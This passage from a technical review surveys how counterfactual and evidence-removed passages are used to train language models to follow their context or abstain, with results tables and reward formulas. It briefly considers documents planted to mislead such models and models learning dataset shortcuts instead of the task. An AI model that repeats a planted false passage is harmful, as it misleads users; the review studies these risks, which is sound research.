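Modern pipelines still work in much the same way. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, released a dataset of 99,094 counterfactual examples in April 2026. They started from 174,640 question-and-answer pairs in SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with longer documents. They also compiled a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers from the SQuAD passages. For each pair, the program does the following:

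1. It finds the named entities in the passage and matches the answer to one of them. The two may be identical, one may contain the other, or they may overlap by at least half.
2. It draws a replacement of the same type from the bank, with up to five attempts to find one between 0.3 and 3 times the length of the original.
3. It replaces every occurrence of the original entity in the passage and makes the replacement the new answer.
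4. It discards the example if it fails any of six checks. For instance, the replacement must not already appear in the original passage, and the original entity must not occur more than ten times.

This takes about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer, and 56.7% of the pairs survive. Most of the losses come from the first step, which rejected 48,412 pairs, or 28% of the total, because the answer matched no named entity. Another 13,272 had no passage, and 12,064 had no suitable replacement in the bank. The rejected answers include descriptive phrases, common nouns and yes-or-no answers. A model trained on the result therefore practices copying names, dates and numbers, but not explaining a cause or deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

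The surviving passages can be incoherent. For a question about which city the actor David Soul comes from, the program changed "Chicago" to "Amritsar", so the passage now places his birth in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. The program also doesn't update pronouns or shortened names, so "he" may remain after a man's name is replaced with a woman's.

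Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples they audited passed, but the audit was automatic and covered only the SQuAD half. It checked that the new entity was present, the old one was absent, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. These checks largely repeat the program's own filters, and none would catch an incoherent swap such as "Amritsar, Illinois". One of the paper's three sample passages doesn't show the swap it is meant to illustrate. The answer should have changed from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the printed passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. This may be only a slip in the paper, which an AI agent researched and drafted under human supervision.

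The paper trains no model on the data, so nobody can tell from it whether the dataset reduces hallucination.

Incoherence matters because a model may have good reason not to rely on a passage that contradicts itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave ChatGPT a sentence in which London had replaced Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but which still mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." despite an instruction to use the evidence. Within the same model family, larger versions relied on memory more than smaller ones, which Xie and colleagues attribute to greater sensitivity to incoherent text. The same models readily accepted false passages that a language model had written from scratch. The memorisation ratio may therefore partly measure a reaction to bad editing, and models may rely on memory less with real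 documents than the ratio suggests.

A risk in training is that the model could learn to follow the passage only when the passage shows signs of a swap. It would then get excellent results on substituted test data but improve little on ordinary documents.

### Keeping parametric knowledge usable

Training only on substituted examples teaches the model to always follow the passage, even though retrieved passages are sometimes useless. Two papers from November 2022 proposed remedies. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) used a method called knowledge-aware fine-tuning to train models to give one answer and state what it was based on.

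The table shows the targets for a DisentQA training question that asks what country borders both Belarus and Romania. The right-hand column applies the format of knowledge-aware fine-tuning to the same question.

| Passage | DisentQA target | Knowledge-aware fine-tuning target |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine | From context: Ukraine. From memory: Ukraine | Ukraine (from context) |
| Altered, with Brazil in place of Ukraine | From context: Brazil. From memory: Ukraine | Brazil (from context) |
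| Unrelated, about an Indian epic | From context: unanswerable. From memory: Ukraine | The model's own earlier answer (irrelevant context) |
| Empty | From context: unanswerable. From memory: Ukraine | The model's own earlier answer (empty context) |

DisentQA used corpus substitution on Natural Questions and fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 model. An ordinary model that gave a single answer followed the altered passage 66.8% of the time. The next table shows how the two-answer models compared. A lower figure in the last column is better, because the two answers should differ when the passage is false.

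| Training examples | Follows the altered passage | Recognises an unrelated passage as useless | Gives the same answer twice for an altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and altered | 76.9% | Not trained to | 92.5% |
| Original, unrelated and empty | 64.6% | 35.6% | 99.7% |
| All four | 84.9% | 99.5% | 18.5% |

Neither addition worked well by itself. When trained without altered passages, the model often gave its remembered answer as the passage's answer, even when the passage was about something else. When trained without the unrelated and empty passages, it almost always gave the same answer twice, although its training data contained thousands of examples with two different answers. On ordinary passages, the model trained on the full mixture was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model (78.1% against 79.3%).

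The answer "from memory" still depends partly on the passage, however. It should be the same whatever the passage, but it was correct 31.1% of the time with no passage and 44.7% with an altered one. The rest of an altered passage still contains clues, such as the list of countries that border Ukraine. Sometimes the model also gave the passage's false answer as its answer from memory. When a passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers. Much of what the model appeared to remember came from the fine-tuning data. On questions whose answers had not occurred there, accuracy without a passage fell to 7.4%.

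Oddly, the model was also more accurate on altered passages than on the originals of the same questions (84.9% against 78.1%). Aharoni and colleagues suspect that it could detect that the altered text was unnatural. Strict scoring might explain part of the gap. They examined 73 original passages on which the full model scored zero but the ordinary model succeeded, and found that 14 of the full model's answers were right, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". After a swap, the passage may offer fewer alternative forms of the name.

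**Knowledge-aware fine-tuning.** Li and colleagues want the model to rank its sources of information, with a relevant passage first, its own knowledge second and an irrelevant passage last. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and M′ the model after it, and let c + q be the passage followed by the question. The aim is

M′(c + q) = a, if the passage contains the answer a

M′(c + q) = M(q), if it does not

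In the second case, the target is whatever the original model answered without a passage, whether right or wrong. This avoids a danger in the noise-based methods described earlier, which use the true answer as the target even when the model has no way to know it. By the source-based definition, an answer from memory is still a hallucination, but the label "(irrelevant context)" at least warns the reader. For example, one question asks how British art survived in Normandy, but its passage covers Norman art in Britain. The fine-tuned model replied "In museums (irrelevant context)", while a conventionally trained one took "stonework or metalwork" from the passage.

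Li and colleagues generated the false answers by giving T5 a few examples of a game of "writing fake answers" and asking it to continue. They then put its suggestion into the passage. In one example, Warsaw Pact ministers met to dissolve their alliance in Russia instead of Hungary. They applied the method to two sizes of T5 and three sizes of PaLM, another Google model, and tested on questions that all five models could answer from memory, where following an altered passage is hardest. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, followed altered passages 24 times as often as it did after conventional fine-tuning, so the conventional rate must have been about 4% at most. It also ignored on-topic but useless passages six times as often.

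The altered facts were only one of the causes. Conventional fine-tuning here always uses the true answer as the target, whether or not the passage contains it. Li and colleagues also trained versions without counterfactual examples and varied how carefully they removed passages that didn't support the answer. The table gives the share of altered passages each model followed.

| Training without counterfactual examples | PaLM (62 billion parameters) | T5 (largest version) |
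|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| Passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| Stricter check, and no TriviaQA data | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA's passages come from a search system and are the least reliable of the four datasets used. Leaving them out of training gave the best result in the table, even though the test used TriviaQA questions. So training on true facts can provide a good part of the benefit credited to false ones, if the passage contains the answer. This also strengthens the doubt about the missing control in the 2021 experiment. Counterfactual examples still helped, however, and reducing their share made the model much less likely to follow altered passages.

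Training on false answers could teach the model those falsehoods. Li and colleagues tested for this by asking the training questions without a passage, before and after fine-tuning, and counting how often the answer matched the false one. The rate rose from 6.1% to 7.2% for the smaller T5 and from 0.6% to 0.7% for the largest PaLM, but fell slightly for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Some matches occur before training because the false answers are plausible guesses. The small increases suggest that memorised falsehoods are a minor problem, at least at this scale of fine-tuning.

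Neither design lets the user choose whether the model answers from the context or from what it learned in training. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, added an instruction to each counterfactual example, either to rely on the context or to ignore it. The same false passage appears with both target answers, and the instruction determines which is right. Without it, the two targets would contradict each other. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples gave the right answer under both instructions for about 90% of new questions of the same kind. It did slightly worse when the question required an extra step of reasoning, and much worse on arithmetic, where a passage might redefine 5 as 9.

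They also found a single direction in the model's internal activations that controls whether it answers from the passage or from memory. Shifting the activations along this direction switched the model between the two, with no instruction in the prompt. The same direction worked in the version of Llama without this fine-tuning, where it produced both correct answers for 73% of questions. Apparently the model already had a mechanism for choosing, and the counterfactual examples mainly taught it when to use that mechanism.

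Learning when to ignore a false statement may be harder for a model than learning to use one. In a small controlled set-up, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that a fine-tuned model learned to use counterfactual statements but not when to ignore them. Its accuracy stayed low when the statement was irrelevant to the question.

### When only some of the passages change

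All of these experiments alter the one passage the model receives. Real systems often retrieve dozens of passages, some of which may be out of date or wrong. Chen and colleagues studied this with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that can read 100 short passages for each question. They made the substitutions only when testing the system.

When Chen and colleagues altered every mention of the answer, the system rarely answered from memory. On Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was 14.1% when the system trained and ran with one passage, and 3.6% with 100. On TriviaQA, it fell from 34.8% to 8.5%. The likely reason is again the quality of the training data. A single retrieved passage contained the Natural Questions answer about half the time, and a set of 100 did 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues caution that this may not hold for models with much more parametric knowledge than the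 one they tested.

Memory seemed to matter more when the passages disagreed. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When half of those were altered at random, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system uses parametric knowledge to break ties. But the altered passages may have been less coherent than the untouched ones, which would favour the original answer even if memory played no part. In a further test with more realistic alternatives, the preference for the original was weaker, which fits this second explanation.

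The answer depended mostly on a few passages. Altering a random quarter of the relevant passages changed the answer in 8% of cases, but altering the highest-ranked quarter changed it in about 30%. With all but the three passages that received the most attention altered, the system still gave the original answer 69% of the time. One convincing false document near the top of the search results could therefore outweigh many correct ones further down.

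Faithfulness alone doesn't determine which answer the system should give here, because the source supports each one. Chen and colleagues argue that the system should not present just one. Its confidence did not reliably indicate a conflict, since it fell on only about half of the Natural Questions items however many passages were altered. They therefore trained a separate classifier to detect conflicts. After training on random name swaps, the classifier scored 98.6% on new conflicts of the same type, but only 13.6% on conflicts caused by ambiguous questions and 28.6% on conflicts between passages written at different times.

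Entity substitution also lets a system keep finding answers by matching nearby words. For example, a question might ask when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the passage might report that they won it in 1995. Chen and colleagues changed such sentences to say that the team "did not win". Even when they had negated every sentence containing the answer, the system still returned it 71% of the time. It seems to have looked for a date near the right words, regardless of the negation. Substituted examples would probably not correct this, because the name or date in the passage is always the right answer.

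## Counterfactual passages written by models, and training by preference or reward

A program that swaps names can make a passage inconsistent, as in "Amritsar, Illinois". A language model can instead write the whole passage around a false answer, so that the details fit together. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, collected such passages by letting a model hallucinate and keeping the useful results. Later researchers also changed the training objective, either training models to prefer the passage's answer to the one they remembered or rewarding them for finding the passage's answer.

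### Hallucinations as training data

Köksal and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and had Google's PaLM 2 write a document that answers each question, followed by the answer. They sampled 24 documents per question, which gave about three different answers on average. One question was who wrote a list of novels that includes *Lace* and *Tiger Eyes*. The right answer is Shirley Conran, but Judy Blume also wrote a book called *Tiger Eyes*, and PaLM 2 wrote a short biography of Blume that credits her with the whole list.

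Two filters then select the documents that are wrong but well grounded:

1. The factuality filter removes correct answers. It first drops exact matches, then asks PaLM 2 whether each remaining answer means the same as the correct one, which catches variants such as "Plutos" for "Plutus".
2. The attribution filter asks PaLM 2 whether the document supports the answer, and drops the example if the probability of "yes" is below 0.5.

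Over 30% of the generated answers matched the correct answer word for word. PaLM 2's check removed more than 45% of the rest, and the attribution filter removed more than half of what remained. The final dataset, CF-TriviaQA, has 19,327 examples. Some of its generated answers are still correct. For example, TriviaQA's answer to a question about a country that borders both Algeria and Libya is Tunisia, and the generated answer is Niger, which is also right.

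The researchers fine-tuned T5 models on this data and tested them on six datasets not used in training. The table gives F1 scores for the 3-billion-parameter model. The middle column is a control, in which PaLM 2 wrote the documents and the researchers kept those with correct answers.

| Test dataset | Original TriviaQA | Model-written, true | Model-written, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.6 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
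| Natural Questions | 66.5 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| HotpotQA (several reasoning steps) | 69.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 63.4 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| AQA (deliberately difficult) | 42.1 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 53.2 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Average of the six | 62.4 | 63.6 | 65.7 |

The counterfactual data raised the average by 3.3 points, although the original training set was four times as large. The control accounts for 1.2 of those points, which leaves about two for the false content. Comparing the two sets is close to the comparison missing from Longpre and colleagues' experiment, but the sets differ in more than whether their documents are true. PaLM 2 supplies a true document only when it gets a question right and a false one only when it gets it wrong, and only about 10,000 questions appear in both sets. The false set probably contains more questions that T5 also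 couldn't answer from memory, and such questions encourage it to read the passage even when the passage is true.

The six test sets contain ordinary passages, not ones altered to create a conflict, so the gains did transfer. The score on TriviaQA itself fell from 85.2 to 81.7. Training on the original and counterfactual data together brought it back to 85.3 and kept nearly all of the gain on the other test sets, with an average of 65.3. The benefit held for every size of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. A smaller version of PaLM 2 was just as useful for writing the documents, and because it hallucinated more, it produced about 50% more usable examples.

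Köksal and colleagues argue that entity substitution brings only limited and inconsistent gains because it creates inconsistent text. The criticism is reasonable, but they based it on modest results in earlier papers and did not test it by training a model on substituted passages. Their average gain was 3.6 points in exact match, while Longpre and colleagues gained 4.4 on NewsQA with substitution. The datasets and baselines differ too much to rank the two methods, but these figures don't show that substitution is worse.

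### Preferring the passage to memory

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO to penalise the remembered answer directly. In each training pair, the preferred response follows the passage, and the rejected response gives the remembered answer, which is true of the world.

The ConFiQA dataset starts from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). It uses entities with popular Wikipedia pages so that models would know the true answers. GPT-4 wrote an accurate description of each entity, and a program then replaced the relevant name and all its variants. The replacement came after the writing because a model asked to write directly about a false fact may ignore or contradict it. ConFiQA therefore still uses entity substitution, but on text that a model wrote for the purpose.

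The dataset has three parts of 6,000 examples each. Questions in the first part require one fact, those in the second require a chain of two to four facts with one altered, and those in the third require a chain with every fact altered. One question in the third part asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the altered passage, Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The preferred response gives reasoning that leads to Komšić, and the rejected one answers Charles III.

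For the single-fact questions, the next table shows the percentage of responses that gave the passage's answer without also giving the true one or denying the passage's claim. The prompt in the second column presents the passage as somebody's opinion and tells the model to answer accordingly.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt only | Fine-tuning on the preferred responses | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
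| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped, which suggests that the rejected response is essential. But in a later study, fine-tuning on similar data raised Llama-3-8B's ConFiQA accuracy from 58.2% to 70.3%, which makes this less certain. DPO helped some models less when the question needed several facts. Llama2-7B reached only 54.3% when one fact in the chain was altered and 52.7% when all were.

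These test conflicts were built the same way as the training conflicts. Bi and colleagues also tested on Natural Questions passages altered by Longpre and colleagues' method, where Qwen2-7B improved from 54.8% to 92.5%, compared with 87.0% for the prompt alone. In a third test, the models were instructed to treat certain facts as changed, and accuracy again rose for all four. These last two tests use different text from the training data, but they still create the conflict by replacing a fact.

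### Rewarding the model for following the passage

DPO needs a good and a bad response for every question. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a program scores them. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to counterfactual passages with a method called CANOE.

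GPT-4o wrote the passages and questions for 10,000 examples based on Wikidata triples. Half of the examples are true: 2,000 state the answer directly, 2,000 require several steps, and 1,000 mix passages about different facts. The other 5,000 are counterfactual versions of these three types. For these, GPT-4o chose a real entity similar to the correct answer and wrote a passage around it from scratch.

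Training uses a variant of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. For each passage c and question q, it works as follows:

1. The model writes seven responses, o₁ to o₇. Each contains some reasoning, an answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words.
2. A program gives each response up to three points. One is for a short answer that exactly matches the expected one, and one is for the correct format. To award the third, it replaces the passage with the response's long answer and asks the question again. The response earns the point if the model can now produce the right short answer.
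3. The program compares each total rᵢ with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ to get an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The training objective, which the model maximises, is

objective = (1/G) Σᵢ min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(πθ ‖ π_ref)

Here G is the number of responses, and wᵢ is the probability of response i under the current model divided by its probability before the update. The clip function keeps wᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε set to 0.2, doubling the probability of a good response increases the objective no more than a 20% rise would, which discourages sudden changes. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original version, with a weight β of 0.04.

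Suppose the passage dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1923. Two responses follow the passage and earn three points each, while five answer "1889" and earn one point each for format. The mean is 1.57 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so the two faithful responses have an advantage of about 1.58 and the others about −0.63. No one has to write a preferred response. But if all seven responses answered "1889", their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the example. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) states this limit in its title.

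The point for the long answer stops the model from copying fragments regardless of the task, which it began to do when Si and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with short answers alone. Asked to summarise an article about a comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". With the extra reward, it wrote a full summary. But this reward tests only whether the long answer leads to the right short answer, so a response could earn the maximum reward and still contain an invented sentence.

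Si and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of summaries in which a checking model found support for every statement.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning on CANOE's data | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Natural Questions with replaced facts | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
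| FaithEval, false science passages | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| ConFiQA questions with true passages | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |

CANOE's result on ConFiQA is little evidence of transfer, because ConFiQA uses the same 41 Wikidata relations and the same kind of popular entity as CANOE's training data. FaithEval is a better test. Its counterfactual part has 1,000 multiple-choice science questions with passages that support a wrong answer. CANOE improved results on FaithEval and on summarisation, which is further still from the training data. It also improved results on Chinese question answering and summarisation, although the training data were in English.

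On half of these tests, ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples did worse than no training, so the training objective evidently makes a large difference. But part of CANOE's advantage may come from its prompt, because Si and colleagues tested it with its training instructions, which ask for reasoning before the answer, and tested the baselines with other prompts.

They also replaced the 5,000 counterfactual examples with true ones and trained again. Average accuracy on short answers was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full mixture and 51.9% for the untrained model, so true passages account for about three quarters of the gain. For longer outputs, the faithfulness score was 69.7 with true passages only, 74.6 with the full mixture and 66.6 without training, so the false passages contributed more than half of the gain.

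Training may not require false passages. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,600 examples from datasets unrelated to FaithEval. One model was rewarded only for correct answers, while another also received a reward based on a question about whether its response was faithful to the context. The second model did better on FaithEval's counterfactual questions, although its average accuracy was slightly lower.

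### Training a model to copy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, started from a pattern in an existing collection of responses by six models. The models that copied more from the passage hallucinated less. To measure copying, they find the runs of words that an answer shares with its passage and compute

κ = Σ|f| / |A| and δ = Σ|f|² / |A|

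where |A| is the length of the answer and |f| is the length of each shared run. A ten-word answer with one copied run of six words and another of two has a κ of 0.8 and a δ of 4. Squaring the lengths rewards long quotations over scattered words.

CopyPasteLLM was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs built from a large model's answers. The large model answered each question in six ways. Three used ordinary prompts, and the other three copied from the passage. Of the copying methods, one selected sentences and put them in order, another added short links between them, and the third revised a draft until it copied enough. Automatic checks removed poor answers, and a judge model chose the best of the rest. Where the dataset supplied a correct answer, the researchers attached it to the chosen response and attached wrong answers to the other copied responses.

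The training set contains 365 questions with their passages, compared with 18,000 for Context-DPO. Each question yields about five preference pairs, so Context-DPO has roughly ten times as many pairs. Of the 365 questions, 241 came from FaithEval, 108 from a biomedical dataset and 16 from the collection that first showed the pattern. None came from ConFiQA. The table gives Long and colleagues' accuracy figures for Llama-3-8B, with the 241 FaithEval training questions removed from the FaithEval test.

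| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, chain with one false fact | ConFiQA, chain of false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | 80.2 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| CANOE | 71.4 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 92.8 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |

Each of the two DPO methods did best on the benchmark that supplied its training data. Long and colleagues mark Context-DPO's ConFiQA scores as results on data used to train it. CopyPasteLLM's ConFiQA scores are the most informative in the table because the model was trained mainly on science questions and still beat CANOE, whose training data closely resemble ConFiQA.

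With the same base model, Context-DPO scores 37.5% on FaithEval in one comparison and 80.2% in the other. Si and colleagues searched each response for keywords, while Long and colleagues asked the model to answer with a single letter, which may explain some of the gap. Published scores for the base model without this training also vary, from 52.0% to 66.5%, so it's unclear whether Context-DPO helps or harms performance on conflicts unlike those in its training data.

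Copying may explain only part of the improvement. When Long and colleagues left out the attached answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Some of this drop was due to format, since the model might mention the right answer in its reasoning and then fail to select it. Leaving out the copied responses also lowered accuracy, so both the responses and the answers seem to help.

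### The cost of following a false passage

A model that follows any passage will also repeat an outdated page or a document planted to mislead it, and the benchmarks count this as success. Context-DPO raised the rate at which Llama2-7B gave ConFiQA's false answer from 61.5% to 92.3%. If an attacker had written those passages, the attack would have worked more often after the training. ConFiQA's scoring also counts a response as a failure if it gives the passage's answer and then points out that the answer is wrong, which many users would consider the best response. GPT-4o scored only 12.1% for faithfulness on the single-fact questions, but some of the responses counted as failures could have protected a user from a false document.

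Recent models seem to be cautious about false passages. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions whose passages contained the evidence needed to answer them. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, declined to answer 14% of the time when the passage was true and 46% when it was counterfactual. The extra refusals are errors by the source-based definition, but they may also be a useful sign that something is wrong with the passage. Training on counterfactual examples would teach the model to suppress that sign.

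The available measurements cover a narrower risk, that the model will forget what it knew or do worse with true passages. Results with true passages are mostly good. CANOE raised accuracy on the true versions of ConFiQA's questions from 59.3% to 84.9%, while Context-DPO left it almost unchanged for Llama-3-8B and raised it from 68.4% to 78.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. CopyPasteLLM also raised the average score on true passages across three base models, from 90.3% to 95.7%. It did less well on biomedical questions with ambiguous evidence, which had initially divided human experts, gaining about two points with one Llama model and losing more than one with another.

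The models also kept most of their knowledge when tested without a passage. Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The largest change in the strictest score was Mistral-7B's fall from 54.7% to 52.7%, and two of the four models improved slightly. Si and colleagues gave CANOE the FaithEval questions without their passages and found that it answered about as accurately as before training.

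But a model can retain a fact and still fail to use it when a passage contradicts it. After Context-DPO, Llama-3-8B gave the true answer to 12.7% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions, down from 44.3%. Long and colleagues found that training barely changed how CopyPasteLLM represented information from the passage, but changed its representations of parametric knowledge much more. They infer that the model learned to rely less on that knowledge. They acknowledge that it may reproduce incorrect source material word for word.

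Retrieved passages, some of which lack the answer, are a more realistic test. On the TriviaQA questions in this test, ordinary fine-tuning on CANOE's data cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 60.2% to 26.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 67.3%. Context-DPO slightly raised accuracy on TriviaQA and slightly lowered it on Natural Questions. None of these experiments put a planted document among genuine ones, so they don't measure how much easier such a model is to mislead.

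The usual reply to the objection is to mix true and false passages, which helps preserve accuracy, as it did with the combined TriviaQA training set. But mixing can't teach a model when to distrust a passage. In all 10,000 examples in CANOE's data, the passage determines the right answer, whether or not the passage is true, so following it is always the best policy.

Telling the model which source to trust deals with this more directly. Minder and colleagues' model learned to follow such instructions with about 90% accuracy, and DisentQA avoids the choice by giving both answers. Both methods leave the decision to the user, who may not know that a document is false. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) describes several methods that adjust the model's reliance on the passage while it is running, including one that compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and strengthens the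 difference. An operator could set this reliance high for a company's own records and lower for web pages.

Training on several passages at once could teach the model to choose between them. *ReCon*, from November 2026, applies GRPO to questions whose passages may contradict one another, the model's memory or both, and rewards agreement with a single target answer. When passages disagree, the model can't follow all of them and needs some basis for choosing. The passages in ConFiQA and CANOE don't provide one because they are plain descriptions with no author, date or publisher. Research cited in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* has found that models take the credibility of a source into account. Counterfactual training data could include these source details, attribute false statements to both reliable and unreliable sources, and vary the target answer with the source's reliability.

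## Removing the evidence and teaching the model to abstain

Counterfactual training rewards a model for finding the answer in its passage, which doesn't prepare it for a passage without one. Researchers therefore delete the sentence that contains the answer, or replace it with a related sentence, and change the target output to a statement that the answer isn't in the passage.

### One question, two contexts

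Zhang and colleagues built PFaithBench, a benchmark released in October 2026, from pairs of contexts that differ as little as possible. Each item has a question, its answer, a context sufficient to answer the question, and an insufficient one. One question asks when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context is a paragraph on private schooling that mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient context ends that sentence after "education" and is otherwise identical. The right response is "1852" with the sufficient context and "I don't know" with the insufficient one.

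The paragraph also lists court cases from 1923 to 1976, so a model that only looks for a year will still find one. But the edit removed the state's name along with the date, which makes the gap easier to spot.

For multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, the researchers swapped one of the necessary passages for an irrelevant one. For single-passage questions from SQuAD, and for the true and counterfactual passages of ConFiQA, a language model rewrote the passage without the evidence. Two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and kept the 762 of 1,000 from SQuAD and 791 of 1,000 from ConFiQA that no longer supported an answer. Nobody checked the 3,997 training pairs. If the rewrites failed as often there, nearly a quarter of the SQuAD training pairs still contain the evidence, and training rewards the model for denying that it is there.

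PFaithBench uses an AI judge to classify each response as correct, wrong or "I don't know". *Sufficient Context* (2024) had used a similar division, but PFaithBench applies it to the same question with and without the evidence. In one counterfactual passage, the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, and Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "Catalan". Without the sentence stating this, it answered "Spanish", reasoning that Cabello was born in Havana.

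Zhang and colleagues call this a leak of parametric knowledge. This is debatable because the passage still gives Havana as the birthplace, and many readers would draw the same inference. Their leakage measure wouldn't count this case, because it is the share of insufficient contexts for which the model gives the reference answer, which here is Catalan.

### What the rewards encourage

Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models answer too readily, because it often scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so a model is no worse off guessing. They trained their model using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with a separate reward for each class of response under each context. They also tried a symmetric version, which penalises a wrong answer as heavily as a needless abstention.

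*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a third scheme for questions that lack necessary information. It withholds the reward for answering such a question but doesn't penalise the answer.

The table compares the three schemes, leaving out the third one's extra rewards for format and length. The last two rows follow from the rewards. Let s be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that the context is sufficient, and let p be the chance that its answer would then be correct. Under the main scheme, the expected rewards are

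answering: s·p − (1 − s)

abstaining: (1 − s) − s

so answering pays when s > 2/(3 + p). The same calculation gives 1/(1 + p) for the symmetric scheme and 1/(2 + p) for the third.

| Context and response | Main PFaithBench reward | Symmetric PFaithBench reward | Reward without a penalty for unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, correct | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sufficient, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
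| Sufficient, "I don't know" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Insufficient, "I don't know" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Insufficient, any answer | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value of s above which answering pays, if p = 0.8 | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| The same, if p = 0.5 | 57% | 67% | 40% |

The symmetric reward therefore encourages a model to abstain on hard questions, while the third scheme encourages it to answer even when the evidence is probably missing. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so these thresholds are only a rough guide to what a model learns.

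### A shortcut through the dataset

It would be easier to take the two contexts for a question from different datasets. In one run, Zhang and colleagues took all the answerable examples from multi-hop data and all the unanswerable ones from SQuAD. In another, they reversed the sources. A third run used both contexts for every question, with pairs from both sources. The table gives the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

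| Training | Multi-hop: answers without evidence | Multi-hop: abstains despite evidence | SQuAD: answers without evidence | SQuAD: abstains despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable SQuAD | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Answerable SQuAD, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

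With mismatched sources, the model mostly learned which dataset's questions to answer. The model trained on unanswerable SQuAD questions would seem almost free of hallucinations if a developer tested it only on such questions. The problem was less severe for Qwen3-4B, which improved on multi-hop questions even with mismatched data, though it improved more with pairs.

Unlike the other runs, the paired run matches the two kinds of context question by question and draws both kinds from both datasets. No run balanced the sources without also matching the questions, so balance alone may account for much of the benefit.

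The paired training also helped on ConFiQA, even though none of the training data came from it. The share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B handled correctly in both contexts rose from 45% to 76% with true passages and from 19% to 42% with counterfactual ones. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen3-4B lost about four points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

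### How many unanswerable examples?

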